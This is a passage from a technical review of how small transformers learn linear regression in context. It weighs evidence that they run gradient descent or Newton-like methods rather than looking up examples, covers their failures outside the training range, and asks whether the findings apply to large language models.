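Starting from zero, one gradient step on the average squared error gives the averaging rule that Garg and colleagues used as a crude baseline, multiplied by the step size. A layer of linear attention can compute this directly because, without the softmax, it can weight each output by a plain inner product. In one very small network, training does find the weights constructed for this computation.

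von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained such a layer on noiseless problems with ten examples in ten dimensions. They compared it with a gradient step whose size they had tuned for the lowest error. On 10,000 new tasks, the two agreed almost perfectly, both in their predictions and in their sensitivities (the gradients with respect to the query).

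Different algorithms can share both of these, so the researchers also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets had the same loss. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained to be applied only once. With some damping, its error fell just as it does under repeated gradient descent.

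This evidence is unusually complete because it covers every operation in the network. But a single layer of linear attention can compute few other useful things. Fu and colleagues cite a proof that a gradient step is the best solution such a layer can implement, so successful training could hardly have produced anything else.

The rule it learns is also inaccurate. With ten Gaussian examples in ten dimensions, its normalised error is about 0.52 even with the best step size, while least squares is exact. The network whose algorithm is clearest is therefore not one of the near-optimal networks that the question about lookup concerns.

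The match becomes less exact in networks closer to ordinary transformers. Von Oswald and colleagues found worse agreement with softmax attention and the usual normalisation than with linear attention, and they had to modify the architecture slightly to reach even that level. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) tested both kinds of attention on a classification task with five classes and 100 examples. A trained linear layer again matched one gradient step. A trained softmax layer matched one step of a prompt-adaptive version of kernel gradient descent, which replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity. The match was slightly off in ten dimensions, perhaps because training had not finished.

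One step of gradient descent in kernel regression, starting from zero, predicts with a sum of labels weighted by similarity, and soft neighbour search does nearly the same. "Gradient descent" and "lookup" can therefore describe the same one-layer calculation, and we can't tell from the algorithm's name which description is better.

More layers also weaken the match. Networks with two or five layers of linear attention predicted better than two or five ordinary gradient steps, and as training went on their sensitivities moved away from those of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues got a close match again with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

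$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_j.$$

In the small example, a $\gamma$ of 0.1 shortens the input (2, 0) to (1.2, 0) and the input (0, 1) to (0, 0.9). The long direction shrinks more, so the condition number falls from 4 to about 1.8. A well-chosen gradient step then leaves at most 28% of the error in any direction, down from 60%. The query changes in the same way, to (1.2, 0.9), so the correct answer is still 7.

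The researchers introduced GD++ after plain gradient descent failed to fit, and for five layers they tuned ten numbers, a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer. A flexible enough family of algorithms will match many networks, so a match found this way is weaker evidence than one predicted beforehand.

This objection has limits, because a five-layer network of this kind with one attention head per layer has about 2,400 weights, and ten tuned numbers could not reproduce the sensitivities of an arbitrary function of that size. GD++ also kept matching the network when the scale of the inputs changed. It is probably a good description of what these networks compute. But averaging the five-layer network's weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, so we don't have the evidence from individual weights that was so strong for one layer.

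Von Oswald and colleagues also tested Garg and colleagues' format, in which inputs and outputs occupy separate positions. In this format, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. The first layer had become sensitive to the position next to each input, apparently to copy the output from there. Such a network does retrieve outputs by position, but it does so to pair them with their inputs before any regression takes place.

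### Progress from layer to layer

Fu and colleagues trained a network with the same design and on the same task as Garg and colleagues, and measured how quickly its predictions improve from layer to layer. To get a prediction from an intermediate layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear output component on that layer's hidden states, the lists of numbers it holds for each position. They then found how many iterations of Newton's method, and how many steps of gradient descent, produced errors most similar to the layer's.

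Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The table above explains how both can be true. Three Newton iterations multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by eight, so a layer that starts at the equivalent of 50 steps ends at 400. (Fu and colleagues start their Newton iteration from a multiple of $S$, which changes the numbers but not the doubling.)

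A repeat of the experiment used inputs that made the problem harder for gradient descent. The inputs had a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the rest, and the directions changed from prompt to prompt, so the network could not learn one fixed correction. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge. The network was as accurate as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as with ordinary inputs.

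This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but much weaker evidence for Newton iteration in particular. BFGS, another method that takes curvature into account, also matched the network's progress from layer to layer, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some such second-order method. They also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton iteration. Their disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than it first looks, because GD++ also corrects for curvature.

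Each new output component shows that a good prediction can be extracted from a layer, but the following layers may not use that prediction. They might use other information in the same hidden states.

Akyürek and colleagues instead trained separate networks of different depths. On noiseless problems, one-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The middle result is odd, because a ridge penalty only does harm when there is no noise. (With noisy outputs, by contrast, the penalty that best fitted their large networks rose with the noise and was always the optimal one.)

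An iterative method that runs out of layers would explain an apparent ridge penalty, because stopping early can have a similar effect. In the small example, eight gradient steps give weights of (2.00, 2.50), and ridge regression with a penalty of 0.2 gives (1.90, 2.50). Both underestimate the weight in the direction that the examples cover least.

### Closed-form solutions in one dimension

With one input dimension, the least-squares answer is a short formula, and it is possible to search a trained network for its parts. For inputs with mean $\bar x$ and variance $V$, outputs with mean $\bar y$, and covariance $C$ between the two, the prediction for a query $u$ is

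$$\bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar x).$$

In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) built a two-layer network that computes this formula. The first layer computes the means and subtracts them. The second computes $C$ and $V$ and then has to divide by $V$, which attention alone cannot do.

Layer normalisation, a standard component that divides a list of numbers by its standard deviation, makes the division possible. Suppose the list is $(V, c, -c, -V)$, where $c$ is very small. Its standard deviation is about $V/\sqrt 2$, so normalising turns $c$ into about $\sqrt2\,c/V$. If $c$ is proportional to $C$, this result is proportional to the required ratio, $C/V$.

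Hagiwara then trained ten networks of the same design on prompts with 50 noisy examples, using the least-squares prediction as the target. If a network divides by $V$ in this way, the factor its second normalisation applies should be proportional to $1/V$ across prompts. The correlation between this factor and $1/V$ was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs and ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the others.

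A run's accuracy did not show whether it used the formula. The run with the lowest error, 0.000058, had a correlation of 0.97. But the run with the highest correlation, 0.99, had an error of 0.000109, slightly worse than the 0.000090 of a run with a correlation of only 0.46. Four well-tuned gradient steps also reach an error of 0.000061.

In the most accurate run, Hagiwara found that the last position supplied the slope of the answer, and the other 50 positions together supplied a constant correction. The constructed network produces the whole answer at the last position, so even this run matches it only in part.

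*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) had earlier reported a similar result with a slightly different network. Two of ten runs again had correlations above 0.9, but the most accurate run had a correlation of 0.51, so some other method must have worked at least as well. In one of the two runs with high correlations, Hagiwara switched off every connection to the output except one, and the network still came close to least squares. This shows which connection carries the answer to the output, but not all the steps that produce the answer.

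These networks are tiny. Hagiwara trained them directly on least-squares predictions and penalised large output weights to make them easier to read, and both choices could favour a compact formula. Even so, networks with the same architecture and training procedure learned different internal calculations with similar errors. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) mentions that, in linear regression, inputs designed to mislead one trained transformer mostly fail to mislead another trained from a different random starting point. Transformers may therefore not all learn the same algorithm.

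### Whether the network uses an estimate of the rule

The lookup question does not depend on which algorithm the network computes. Direct inversion, gradient descent and Newton iteration all estimate the hidden weights from the examples and apply the estimate to the query. Even the poor estimate (1.92, 1.08) in the table is a rule inferred from the prompt, and it gives an answer for any query, however far from the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes in-context ridge regression as "computing a data-dependent estimator inside its activations". We can reject lookup among the prompt's examples by showing that a network forms such an estimate and uses it to answer.

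The stored-task predictor also applies a weight vector to the query. Evidence of such a vector inside the network is therefore evidence against task recall only if the vector is also correct for tasks that were not in the training set.

If researchers found no weight vector in the network, that would not be evidence for lookup either. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, illustrate this with the rule $y = wx$ and a single example $(x_1, y_1)$. A network can compute $w = y_1/x_1$ and multiply it by the query, or it can compute the ratio of the query to $x_1$ and multiply $y_1$ by that ratio. The second method gives the same correct answer without computing $w$.

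Akyürek and colleagues looked for the estimate with probes, small networks trained to recover a chosen quantity from a frozen model's hidden states. They probed for the moment vector $X^\top y$, which is (8, 3) in the small example, and for the least-squares weights. In the 16-layer network, a probe could recover the moment vector from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12. Most regression methods would produce them in that order.

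A probe can recover a quantity that the network never computed. The prompt determines the least-squares weights, so a sufficiently powerful probe could do the regression itself. Two results from Akyürek and colleagues partly address this problem. Their probes failed on the input layer, so the probes could not do the whole calculation from raw data. Probes for the moments also did much worse on a control network that was trained with one fixed weight vector and so did not need to learn the weights from the prompt.

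The probes could still have completed a calculation that the network left unfinished. A two-layer probe recovered the weights better than a linear one, so they can't simply be read off the hidden states. If the hidden states contain $S$ and $X^\top y$, for instance, a nonlinear probe might do the final division itself. The experiment shows that the estimate can be decoded, but even if the network does hold the finished weights, its answer may not depend on them.

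To show that a network uses its internal estimate of $w$, researchers have to change the estimate and see whether the answer changes to match. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with 25 small transformers trained on $y = wx$, with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers. The training data contained 5,000 values of $w$ between −0.75 and 0.75. Smaller networks often had no detectable encoding of $w$, while larger ones usually had one that a linear probe could read. In the best networks, the encoding and the predictions improved together over the course of a prompt.

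The researchers then estimated how the hidden states depend on $w$ and edited them to match $w = 0.5$. If the examples imply a weight of 0.2 and the query is 0.6, the normal answer is 0.12, and a network that uses the edited estimate should answer 0.30. The answers changed as predicted in four of the 25 networks. The edit worked partly in five more, and in some of these the outputs corresponded to weights of both 0.5 and −0.5, as would happen if the network stored $w^2$, which doesn't preserve the sign of $w$. The edit failed in the remaining 16.

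The four successes are the most direct evidence that a network trained on regression answers using an estimated rule. Nearest-neighbour prediction would also be fairly accurate in one dimension, but a network that copied the output of a nearby example would have no internal number that rescales its answers to all queries. Recall of stored tasks would be accurate within the training range, where 5,000 values of $w$ leave almost no gaps, but the networks also generalised to weights between 0.75 and 1 in size, for which they had no stored tasks.

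Kantamneni and colleagues propose that editing a quantity should work if and only if the network uses it. The "only if" half seems sound, but the 16 failures are harder to interpret. A network could keep several copies of $w$, encode it in a way the edit missed, or reach its answer without computing $w$. So the experiment shows that a few small networks use $w$, but leaves the question open for most of those tested.

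Other researchers have trained networks to write out the estimate. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the network has to output the weight vector after a series of intermediate outputs. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies the same task with one layer of linear attention and finds that training can lead to the heavy-ball method, a form of gradient descent in which each step also includes a fraction of the previous one. The estimate can be read from these networks without a probe, but they were trained to output it, whereas Garg and colleagues' network was trained only to produce answers.

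For that network and others of its size, the probes of Akyürek and colleagues and the layer-by-layer predictions of Fu and colleagues show only what can be decoded, because neither group edited an estimate and measured how the answer changed. The evidence that the network uses an estimate comes from its behaviour. On tasks absent from training, its prediction changes with the query at the rates given by the least-squares weights, so the network acts on an estimate of the rule in effect, wherever and however it stores that estimate.

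## Failures outside the training distribution

A network can base its predictions on an accurate estimate of the rule in ordinary prompts and still use a method that fails on unusual ones. With enough noiseless examples, least squares gives the right answer for inputs and weights of any size and in any direction. A network that has learned least squares as a general routine should therefore keep working on prompts unlike those it trained on.

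### Moderate changes to the prompts

Garg and colleagues tested their trained network on several kinds of unfamiliar prompt, including one with skewed inputs, whose variance was 400 times larger in the widest direction than in the narrowest. The network matched least squares up to 10 examples, but then its error levelled off, while the error of least squares fell to zero. In most cases the network's error was still less than half that of the nearest-neighbour rule. The network's design does not seem to have caused this failure, because Fu and colleagues' network had the same design and solved similarly skewed problems after training on them.

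Another test added noise of variance 1 to the outputs. Least squares is known to predict badly on noisy data when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, because it fits the noise almost exactly. With $k$ examples in 20 dimensions, noise adds $1/(k-21)$ to its average normalised error, so the added error is 1 at 22 examples and about 0.05 at 40. The network's error curve has the same hump, although it does not follow least squares closely near 20 examples. Ridge regression would avoid the hump, but training on noiseless prompts did not reward a penalty on large weights. The shared hump is good evidence that the network and least squares share a method, since averaging neighbouring outputs does not produce one.

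Garg and colleagues also multiplied either the weight vector or all the inputs by a constant. The table gives the network's error with 40 examples, where least squares is exact at every scale.

| Factor | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights scaled | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs scaled | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

The network still predicts well when the weights are larger than in training. Random weight vectors in 20 dimensions nearly all have similar lengths, so one three times as long practically never occurs in training, yet the error stays below 3% of the error from always guessing 0. Changes to the inputs do much more damage. Tripling the inputs also triples the outputs, but the error is about 20 times larger than when the weights are tripled, so large outputs can't be the main cause of the damage.

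### Input directions absent from training

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) ran a harsher test in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained a GPT-2-style network on 20-dimensional problems whose inputs all lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace, while the weight vectors varied in all 20 dimensions. They then tested it on new tasks with inputs from that subspace, from the 10 dimensions orthogonal to it, and from the full space.

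The network did well on inputs from the subspace used in training and badly on inputs from the other subspace. When Hill and colleagues mixed components from both in varying proportions, the error rose gradually with the share from the untrained subspace. Restricting the weight vectors instead of the inputs gave similar results. Least squares does equally well in both subspaces, so they conclude that the network had not learned least squares.

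They add that the network falls short even on familiar prompts, where the error of least squares is several orders of magnitude lower once there are enough examples. This argument is weaker, because an exact method has no error on noiseless data apart from rounding, so any approximation will look far worse. The ridge regression baseline also had an error orders of magnitude higher than least squares, and it is plainly a regression method.

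The failure in the unfamiliar subspace has an explanation that does not depend on which method the network learned. Let $E$ be the learned matrix that converts each input into a hidden state, and let $\delta_i$ describe how the loss responds to the hidden state at position $i$. The gradient that adjusts $E$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E} = \sum_i \delta_i\, x_i^\top .$$

For a direction $v$ at right angles to every training input, this gives

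$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E}\,v = \sum_i \delta_i\,(x_i \cdot v) = 0 .$$

Plain gradient descent therefore leaves $Ev$, the network's encoding of that direction, at its random starting value. There are two small exceptions. The outputs, padded with zeros, enter through the same matrix and so train one more direction. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each entry's step separately, can also change $Ev$, but only as a side effect of fitting the other directions. The network would fail in the unfamiliar subspace however well it had learned regression in the familiar one.

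If this explanation is right, a network that has trained on every direction should handle an unfamiliar subspace. Garg and colleagues tested this by training a network on all 20 dimensions and then confining each test prompt to a random 10-dimensional subspace. The error was 0.036 at 10 examples, 0.0014 at 20 and 0.00057 at 40, close to the behaviour of least squares. Between 10 and 20 examples, such inputs are linearly dependent, which practically never happens in a full-dimensional prompt of that length. The network's early training used prompts confined to a few fixed coordinates, but a network trained without this stage was about as accurate and robust.

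The network also does more than least squares on the familiar components of its inputs. Hill and colleagues tested this by applying least squares to only the familiar part of each input, while leaving the outputs unchanged, and found that the network's errors differed from this rule's. On ordinary full-space prompts with 40 examples, the rule would have a normalised error of about 0.67, because it misses half of each answer and the missing half also acts as noise in the examples. The difference fits the explanation, because random weights pass the unfamiliar components on as interference instead of removing them.

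In a simpler model, training does remove the part of the estimate that lies outside the directions seen in training. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, studied one layer of linear attention trained on weight vectors from a single subspace. The best such layer takes one gradient step and projects the result onto that subspace. If new weight vectors lie at an angle $\theta$ to the subspace, the projection discards a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the answer's variance, however many examples the prompt contains. This share is 25% at 30 degrees and 100% at 90 degrees. The layer still calculates an estimate from the examples, but fails because the projection discards part or all of it. So failure in unseen directions does not show that a network lacks a regression method.

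Hill and colleagues' result also doesn't support lookup among the examples in the prompt. Rules that copy or average by distance depend only on the distances between inputs, which have the same distribution in both subspaces, so these rules would do equally well in both. Recall of stored tasks does predict the failure, because the model could not learn in training how a weight vector acts in the unfamiliar directions. But a regression method that processes those directions through untrained weights predicts the same failure.

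Hill and colleagues found that the network's last hidden states separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. For each prompt, they took the hidden states at every input position just before the final output step and calculated the directions in which those states varied most. In familiar prompts, two directions dominated and were almost the same every time. In unfamiliar prompts, the variation was spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt. The researchers call the stable pair a spectral signature.

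To measure how reliable the signature is, they defined a region intended to contain 95% of familiar prompts, based on how closely each prompt's two leading directions matched the typical ones. It contained 94% of new familiar prompts and 19% of those from the orthogonal subspace. For a network trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the signature depends on what the network trained on. The signature also correlates with low error, so its absence is a useful warning sign. But it describes only the end of the computation, and either a broken regression routine or a failed search could leave the last layer in an unfamiliar state.

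### Collapse as the coefficients grow

Missing directions cannot explain every failure. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials with a single input. The simplest are lines, $f(x) = a + bx$, which two noiseless examples determine. For training, they drew inputs and coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. At test time, they kept the same input distribution but drew coefficients from the wider range between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$.

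The table gives the squared errors for lines, without normalisation.

| Method | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=3$ | $\sigma=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.29 |
| Kernel-weighted average (Gaussian kernel) | 0.023 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Kernel ridge regression (Gaussian kernel) | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.057 |
| Kernel ridge regression (polynomial kernel) | 0.000022 | 0.00021 | 0.00067 |

Least squares stays exact throughout. The transformer is the most accurate of the four methods in the training range and the least accurate at both larger scales. Its error grows partly because the answers themselves grow, but it also grows relative to them. As a share of the error from always guessing 0, it rises from almost nothing to 15% at $\sigma=3$ and 37% at $\sigma=5$. The curves for polynomials of degree 2 to 6 look much the same.

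Naim and colleagues argue that a standard regression algorithm would not collapse in this way. They are right, and the point applies to more than regression. In least squares, ridge regression, nearest-neighbour prediction and both forms of kernel regression, the weight on each example's output depends only on the inputs. If all the outputs triple, the prediction triples and the squared error grows ninefold. The kernel rules in the table roughly follow this pattern, while the transformer's error grows almost 70,000-fold. When the researchers tested this directly by multiplying every output in a prompt by a constant, the transformer's predictions grew by less than that constant.

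The collapse is therefore evidence against copying or averaging the outputs in the prompt as much as against least squares. A network that used neighbour search would have done better far from the training range. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024) reports earlier experiments on lines that included a three-neighbour average as a baseline. With coefficients ten times larger than in training, the baseline's squared error was about 4, while a 12-layer transformer's was 73.5.

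Recall of stored tasks is harder to dismiss here than in the 20-dimensional problem, which would take an impossible number of stored vectors. A line has only two coefficients, so about 80,000 evenly scattered stored lines would be enough to match the transformer's error in the training range. Recall would also fail outside that range. With many examples, a network that always answered with the best-fitting line whose coefficients lie between −1 and 1 would have a squared error of about 0.22 at $\sigma=2$, 1.2 at $\sigma=3$ and 5.7 at $\sigma=5$. The transformer's errors are lower, at 0.04, 0.62 and 4.29.

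The two sets of errors rise similarly, but the transformer does better at every scale, especially just outside the training range. It must be extending its answers to some lines unlike any it trained on, which strict recall would not do. Still, the similarity is a reason to be cautious about using the collapse as evidence. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution also rules out coefficients beyond 1, so a network that calculated its answers and made full use of that limit would fail in the same way as one that had memorised a dense set of lines.

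In their 2024 paper, Naim and colleagues suggest a mixture of the two, in which the network stores patterns from training sequences, finds those close to the prompt and adjusts them to fit. They acknowledge that they have not shown that transformers work this way, but they reject pure memorisation because the training data far exceed what the network could store. The proposal doesn't specify how the network combines the stored patterns, so it can't yet be tested against the error at a given scale.

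### The bound on the output

In their later paper, Naim and colleagues prove that a standard transformer cannot perform least squares at all scales. The proof rests on the final normalisation, a step that rescales the last hidden state before the network converts it into a prediction. With 256 numbers in the hidden state, the rescaled list has a length of at most $\sqrt{256} = 16$. The network then multiplies its entries by learned factors $\gamma$ and adds learned offsets $\beta$. If the output step takes the inner product with a vector $v$ and adds a constant $c$, then

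$$|\text{prediction}| \;\le\; \|v\|\,\big(16\,\max_j |\gamma_j| + \|\beta\|\big) + |c| .$$

The bound on the network's output depends only on quantities that are fixed after training, so it is the same for every prompt. A sloping line exceeds any bound, so the network must be wrong for inputs far enough from zero.

The theorem is correct but gives little information about the method inside the network. It would also apply to a transformer that did perfect regression for answers up to a million. Its significance depends on where the limit lies, and the 2024 experiments suggest that training strongly influences that limit. When the inputs and coefficients ranged from −5 to 5, predictions levelled off near −30 and 30, the most extreme values that could occur in training, since $5 \times 5 + 5 = 30$.

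If the limit were the only problem, the network might be computing the right answer internally and then cutting it off. To test this, Naim and colleagues first removed the final normalisation from a trained network. The squared error jumped to 434 even in the training range, but this result is uninformative because the output step had learned to work with normalised states. They then trained a new network without the final normalisation. It was slightly more accurate in the training range, but its accuracy collapsed outside it just as before. The table compares this network's squared error on lines with that of other designs.

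| Design | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=3$ | $\sigma=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.29 |
| No final normalisation | 0.0000044 | 0.63 | 5.11 |
| Linear attention instead of softmax | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 3.47 |
| Network without attention | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 7.77 |
| Transformer with ridge regression built in | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Naim and colleagues also blame attention. As the query moved away from the training range, the first layer's attention concentrated on fewer positions, down to the equivalent of about 1.8 when queries came from a range nine times wider. This resembles a search that settles on one or two examples but does not establish one, because the measurement does not show which positions receive the weight, and their analysis of a single layer suggests that some heads attend to the query itself. Making the attention more even, whether after training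 or throughout it, did not prevent the collapse.

The network without attention makes a purely architectural explanation less convincing. It converts each example into a list of numbers, averages the lists and combines the average with the query. It also has no final normalisation, and its errors are even larger. The collapse may therefore be common among networks that learn a numerical rule from a limited range of data. The last design avoids it because the transformer processes only the inputs, and an exact ridge regression step handles the outputs.

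### Limited precision

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested whether transformers reach the precision expected in numerical computing. An iterative solver such as gradient descent can keep improving its answer until it reaches the computer's rounding error. On noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions, adding layers at first improved transformers faster than adding steps improved gradient descent. The gains then faded, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The best mean squared error was around $10^{-8}$, about a million times worse than that of gradient descent. An earlier paper by the same group, *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, reported a plateau at $10^{-5}$, so the level varies between experiments.

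Difficulty with multiplication is one likely cause of these failures. Gradient descent and Newton iteration both multiply numbers from the prompt, and Liu and colleagues proved that a single softmax attention head in one layer cannot do this exactly for all inputs. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and to add them in fixed proportions with a squared error of $10^{-8}$, but an eight-layer transformer trained to multiply reached only $10^{-6}$.

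The plateau that separates the transformer from a textbook solver is a strong argument against exact arithmetic, but not against calculation. The squared error at the plateau, $10^{-8}$, means a typical error of about 0.0001. To get that close by recalling the nearest stored weight vector, a network would need more than $10^{20}$ stored vectors, even in five dimensions.

Liu and colleagues' other test is stronger evidence against a general routine. They made the hidden weights ten times larger without making the examples' inputs any harder or easier to work with. The squared error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of about $10^8$. The error of any rule that is linear in the outputs would have grown by a factor of 100, and the error of gradient descent with a fixed number of steps stayed at the same order of magnitude. Naim and colleagues found the same weakness with one input dimension,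 where Liu and colleagues used five.

### A real procedure with a limited range

These results rule out the claim that the trained networks contain a least-squares routine that works for any numbers. The networks may still contain a regression procedure that works only for prompts within a certain range. Some ordinary procedures have such limits. For example, gradient descent with a fixed step size $\eta$ converges only if $\eta$ is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$, so a step size that works for one scale of inputs can fail at another.

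For the earlier example with inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), 32 steps of size 0.2 were enough. If the inputs are three times larger, each step multiplies the error in the first weight by −6.2, and the estimate diverges. If they are three times smaller, 5% of the error in the first weight and 49% of the error in the second remain after 32 steps. Tripling the hidden weights instead leaves the same small fraction of the error as before. Garg and colleagues' network also lost accuracy when the inputs were scaled up or down, and lost less when the weights were scaled, as a solver tuned to one input scale would.

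Naim and colleagues found a similar difference in a nonlinear problem with ten input dimensions. In the training range, the network's error was 23% of the error from always guessing 0. Tripling the inputs raised this figure to 77%, and making the outputs ten times larger instead raised it to 79%.

A badly chosen step size cannot explain the collapse on lines, however, because the inputs there did not change and gradient descent is linear in the outputs whatever its step size. The procedure in the network would have to contain approximations that are accurate only for numbers of the size seen in training. Liu and colleagues' results on multiplication make this plausible, but no one has traced the collapse to that cause. The linear-attention network is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since linear attention can multiply exactly, although other parts of that network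 may still be sensitive to scale.

If a network has learned a procedure that works only over a limited range, that range should at least depend on training. Naim and colleagues observed this when they trained on wider distributions. A network trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had a squared error of 0.03 at $\sigma=5$, compared with 4.29 for the original network, and began to fail noticeably at about $\sigma=7$. It was also less precise, with an error of 0.01 at $\sigma=1$. Goddard and colleagues' results also suggest that the range depends on training, since a wide enough spread of training tasks produced success even in regions that contained none.

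Another test, by Naim and colleagues, was less favourable. They shrank the outputs to a familiar size and then enlarged the answer again, which should help if only the size of the outputs is wrong. Errors far from the training range fell, but the error within it rose from 0.000009 to 0.10. The result is hard to interpret because rescaling each prompt by its own outputs may have turned ordinary prompts into unusual ones. Size is not the only limit, since a network trained on inputs between 0 and 1 failed on inputs between −1 and 0, which have the same magnitudes.

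Failure outside the training range doesn't show whether a network calculates answers or looks them up, because either method can have a limited range. The better evidence is how the network predicts on tasks inside the range that fall between the training tasks. When the tasks are straight lines, the training tasks lie so close together that accurate predictions between them prove little. In 20 dimensions the training tasks lie far apart, yet Garg and colleagues' network still predicts accurately between them, and its failures at other scales do not change that result.

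## Whether the result carries over to language models

Garg and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn to do regression. Their network has 9.5 million parameters and has never processed text, so studying it cannot settle whether GPT-4 or Claude does anything similar when it answers a prompt.

### What one small network can refute

The small network shows that training a transformer to predict the next item can produce something other than a retrieval system. Garg and colleagues used GPT-2's layout and trained the network only to predict, yet it is far more accurate than it could be by averaging outputs from the prompt, picking the best stored weight vector or copying the answer of the closest stored prompt. The architecture and training objective are therefore not enough to show that a language model only retrieves.

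Kambhampati bases his claim that language models do approximate retrieval on both their training objective and tests of the models themselves, such as the disguised planning problems. A regression network's performance has no bearing on the results of those tests.

The regression network also cannot show how often a language model retrieves answers. A language model responds to many kinds of prompt, and it may recall an answer to one and calculate an answer to the next. In regression, the same architecture recalled its training tasks when it was trained on 64 of them, but stopped doing so above the diversity threshold. Nobody knows how many distinct versions of a given task a language model's training text contained, so nobody can tell whether that task falls above or below such a threshold.

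### How language models differ from the regression networks

The most important difference between Garg and colleagues' network and a language model is training. Garg and colleagues trained their network only on regression prompts, so every improvement in its regression method lowered its training error. A language model trains on text, where lists of numbers that follow a hidden linear rule are rare. If it learns regression at all, it does so as a by-product, and a cruder method may be good enough for the few passages where regression would help.

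Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the effect of this difference with the frozen GPT-2 in which they had found attention heads for neighbour search. On conjunctions of 28 bits, GPT-2 did somewhat better than the nearest-neighbour rule and much better than a network with random internal weights. But it fell well short of the near-perfect accuracy of transformers they trained fully on the task. A new input component turned each list of bits into a vector, so the shortfall cannot be due to how language models split up text. GPT-2 had picked up some ability to learn from examples, but much less than direct training provides.

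The format of the numbers also matters. A regression network receives each input as a vector, so inputs with similar values start close together. A language model receives tokens, the pieces into which it splits text, and has to learn that 6.99 is close to 7.00. Its training loss ignores numerical distance. If the correct token is "7" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.9 goes to "6" or to "1". *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) describes this as a known limitation of language models used for regression.

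Even a language model with perfect probabilities could miss the Bayes-optimal prediction. If the examples leave a 60% chance that the answer is 2 and a 40% chance that it is 8, the best prediction under squared error is the average, 4.4. A model that always outputs its most probable token will answer 2. A poor score can therefore reflect trouble with digits or with the choice of output, even if the model has a sound method for estimating the rule. A method that works on vectors may also fail when the inputs are converted to tokens.

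Presentation can also matter a great deal for other structured data. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, cites an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues that varied only the wording used to describe a graph (a set of points and the links between them). Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

Many prompts for language models also leave out information needed for the answer. To complete the translation prompt that ends with *chien*, a model must have learned in training that the word means *dog*, whereas enough noiseless regression examples determine the answer completely. Success at regression therefore isn't evidence of how a model handles the translation, although both count as in-context learning.

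The tests for recall in regression depend on knowing which tasks the network trained on. Outsiders do not know what text a commercial language model trained on, so they have to invent problems that the text is unlikely to contain or disguise familiar ones. With either method, they cannot be certain that the model is not recalling an answer.

### Tests with invented rules

Bhattamishra and colleagues invented problems by choosing logical rules at random. Some rules were conjunctions, and others depended on a majority of the bits. They gave LLaMA-2-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 a short instruction to act as a learning algorithm, followed by labeled strings of bits and a final string to label. For each number of examples, they estimated accuracy from 100 prompts with different rules.

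With up to 7 bits, all three models did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour rule. With 15 bits, GPT-4 did best and slightly outperformed the rule. The researchers point out that there are $2^{128}$ possible functions of 7 bits, so the models almost certainly learned from the examples alone.

That number overstates the difficulty. In a conjunction, each bit must be 1, must be 0 or does not matter, so there are only $3^7 = 2{,}187$ conjunctions of 7 bits. A model that has learned "and" rules only has to pick one of these, which takes about 11 bits of information. Although the prompts were almost certainly new, they used a familiar type of rule.

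Short strings also make copying easier. There are only 32 strings of 5 bits, so if the strings are uniformly random, the query has about an 80% chance of appearing with its label among 50 examples. The chance falls to about 32% for 7 bits and, even with 100 examples, to 0.3% for 15 bits. The 15-bit test is therefore the most informative. But an accuracy of around 80% over 100 prompts has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so GPT-4's slight lead over nearest-neighbour prediction is weak evidence that it used a better method.

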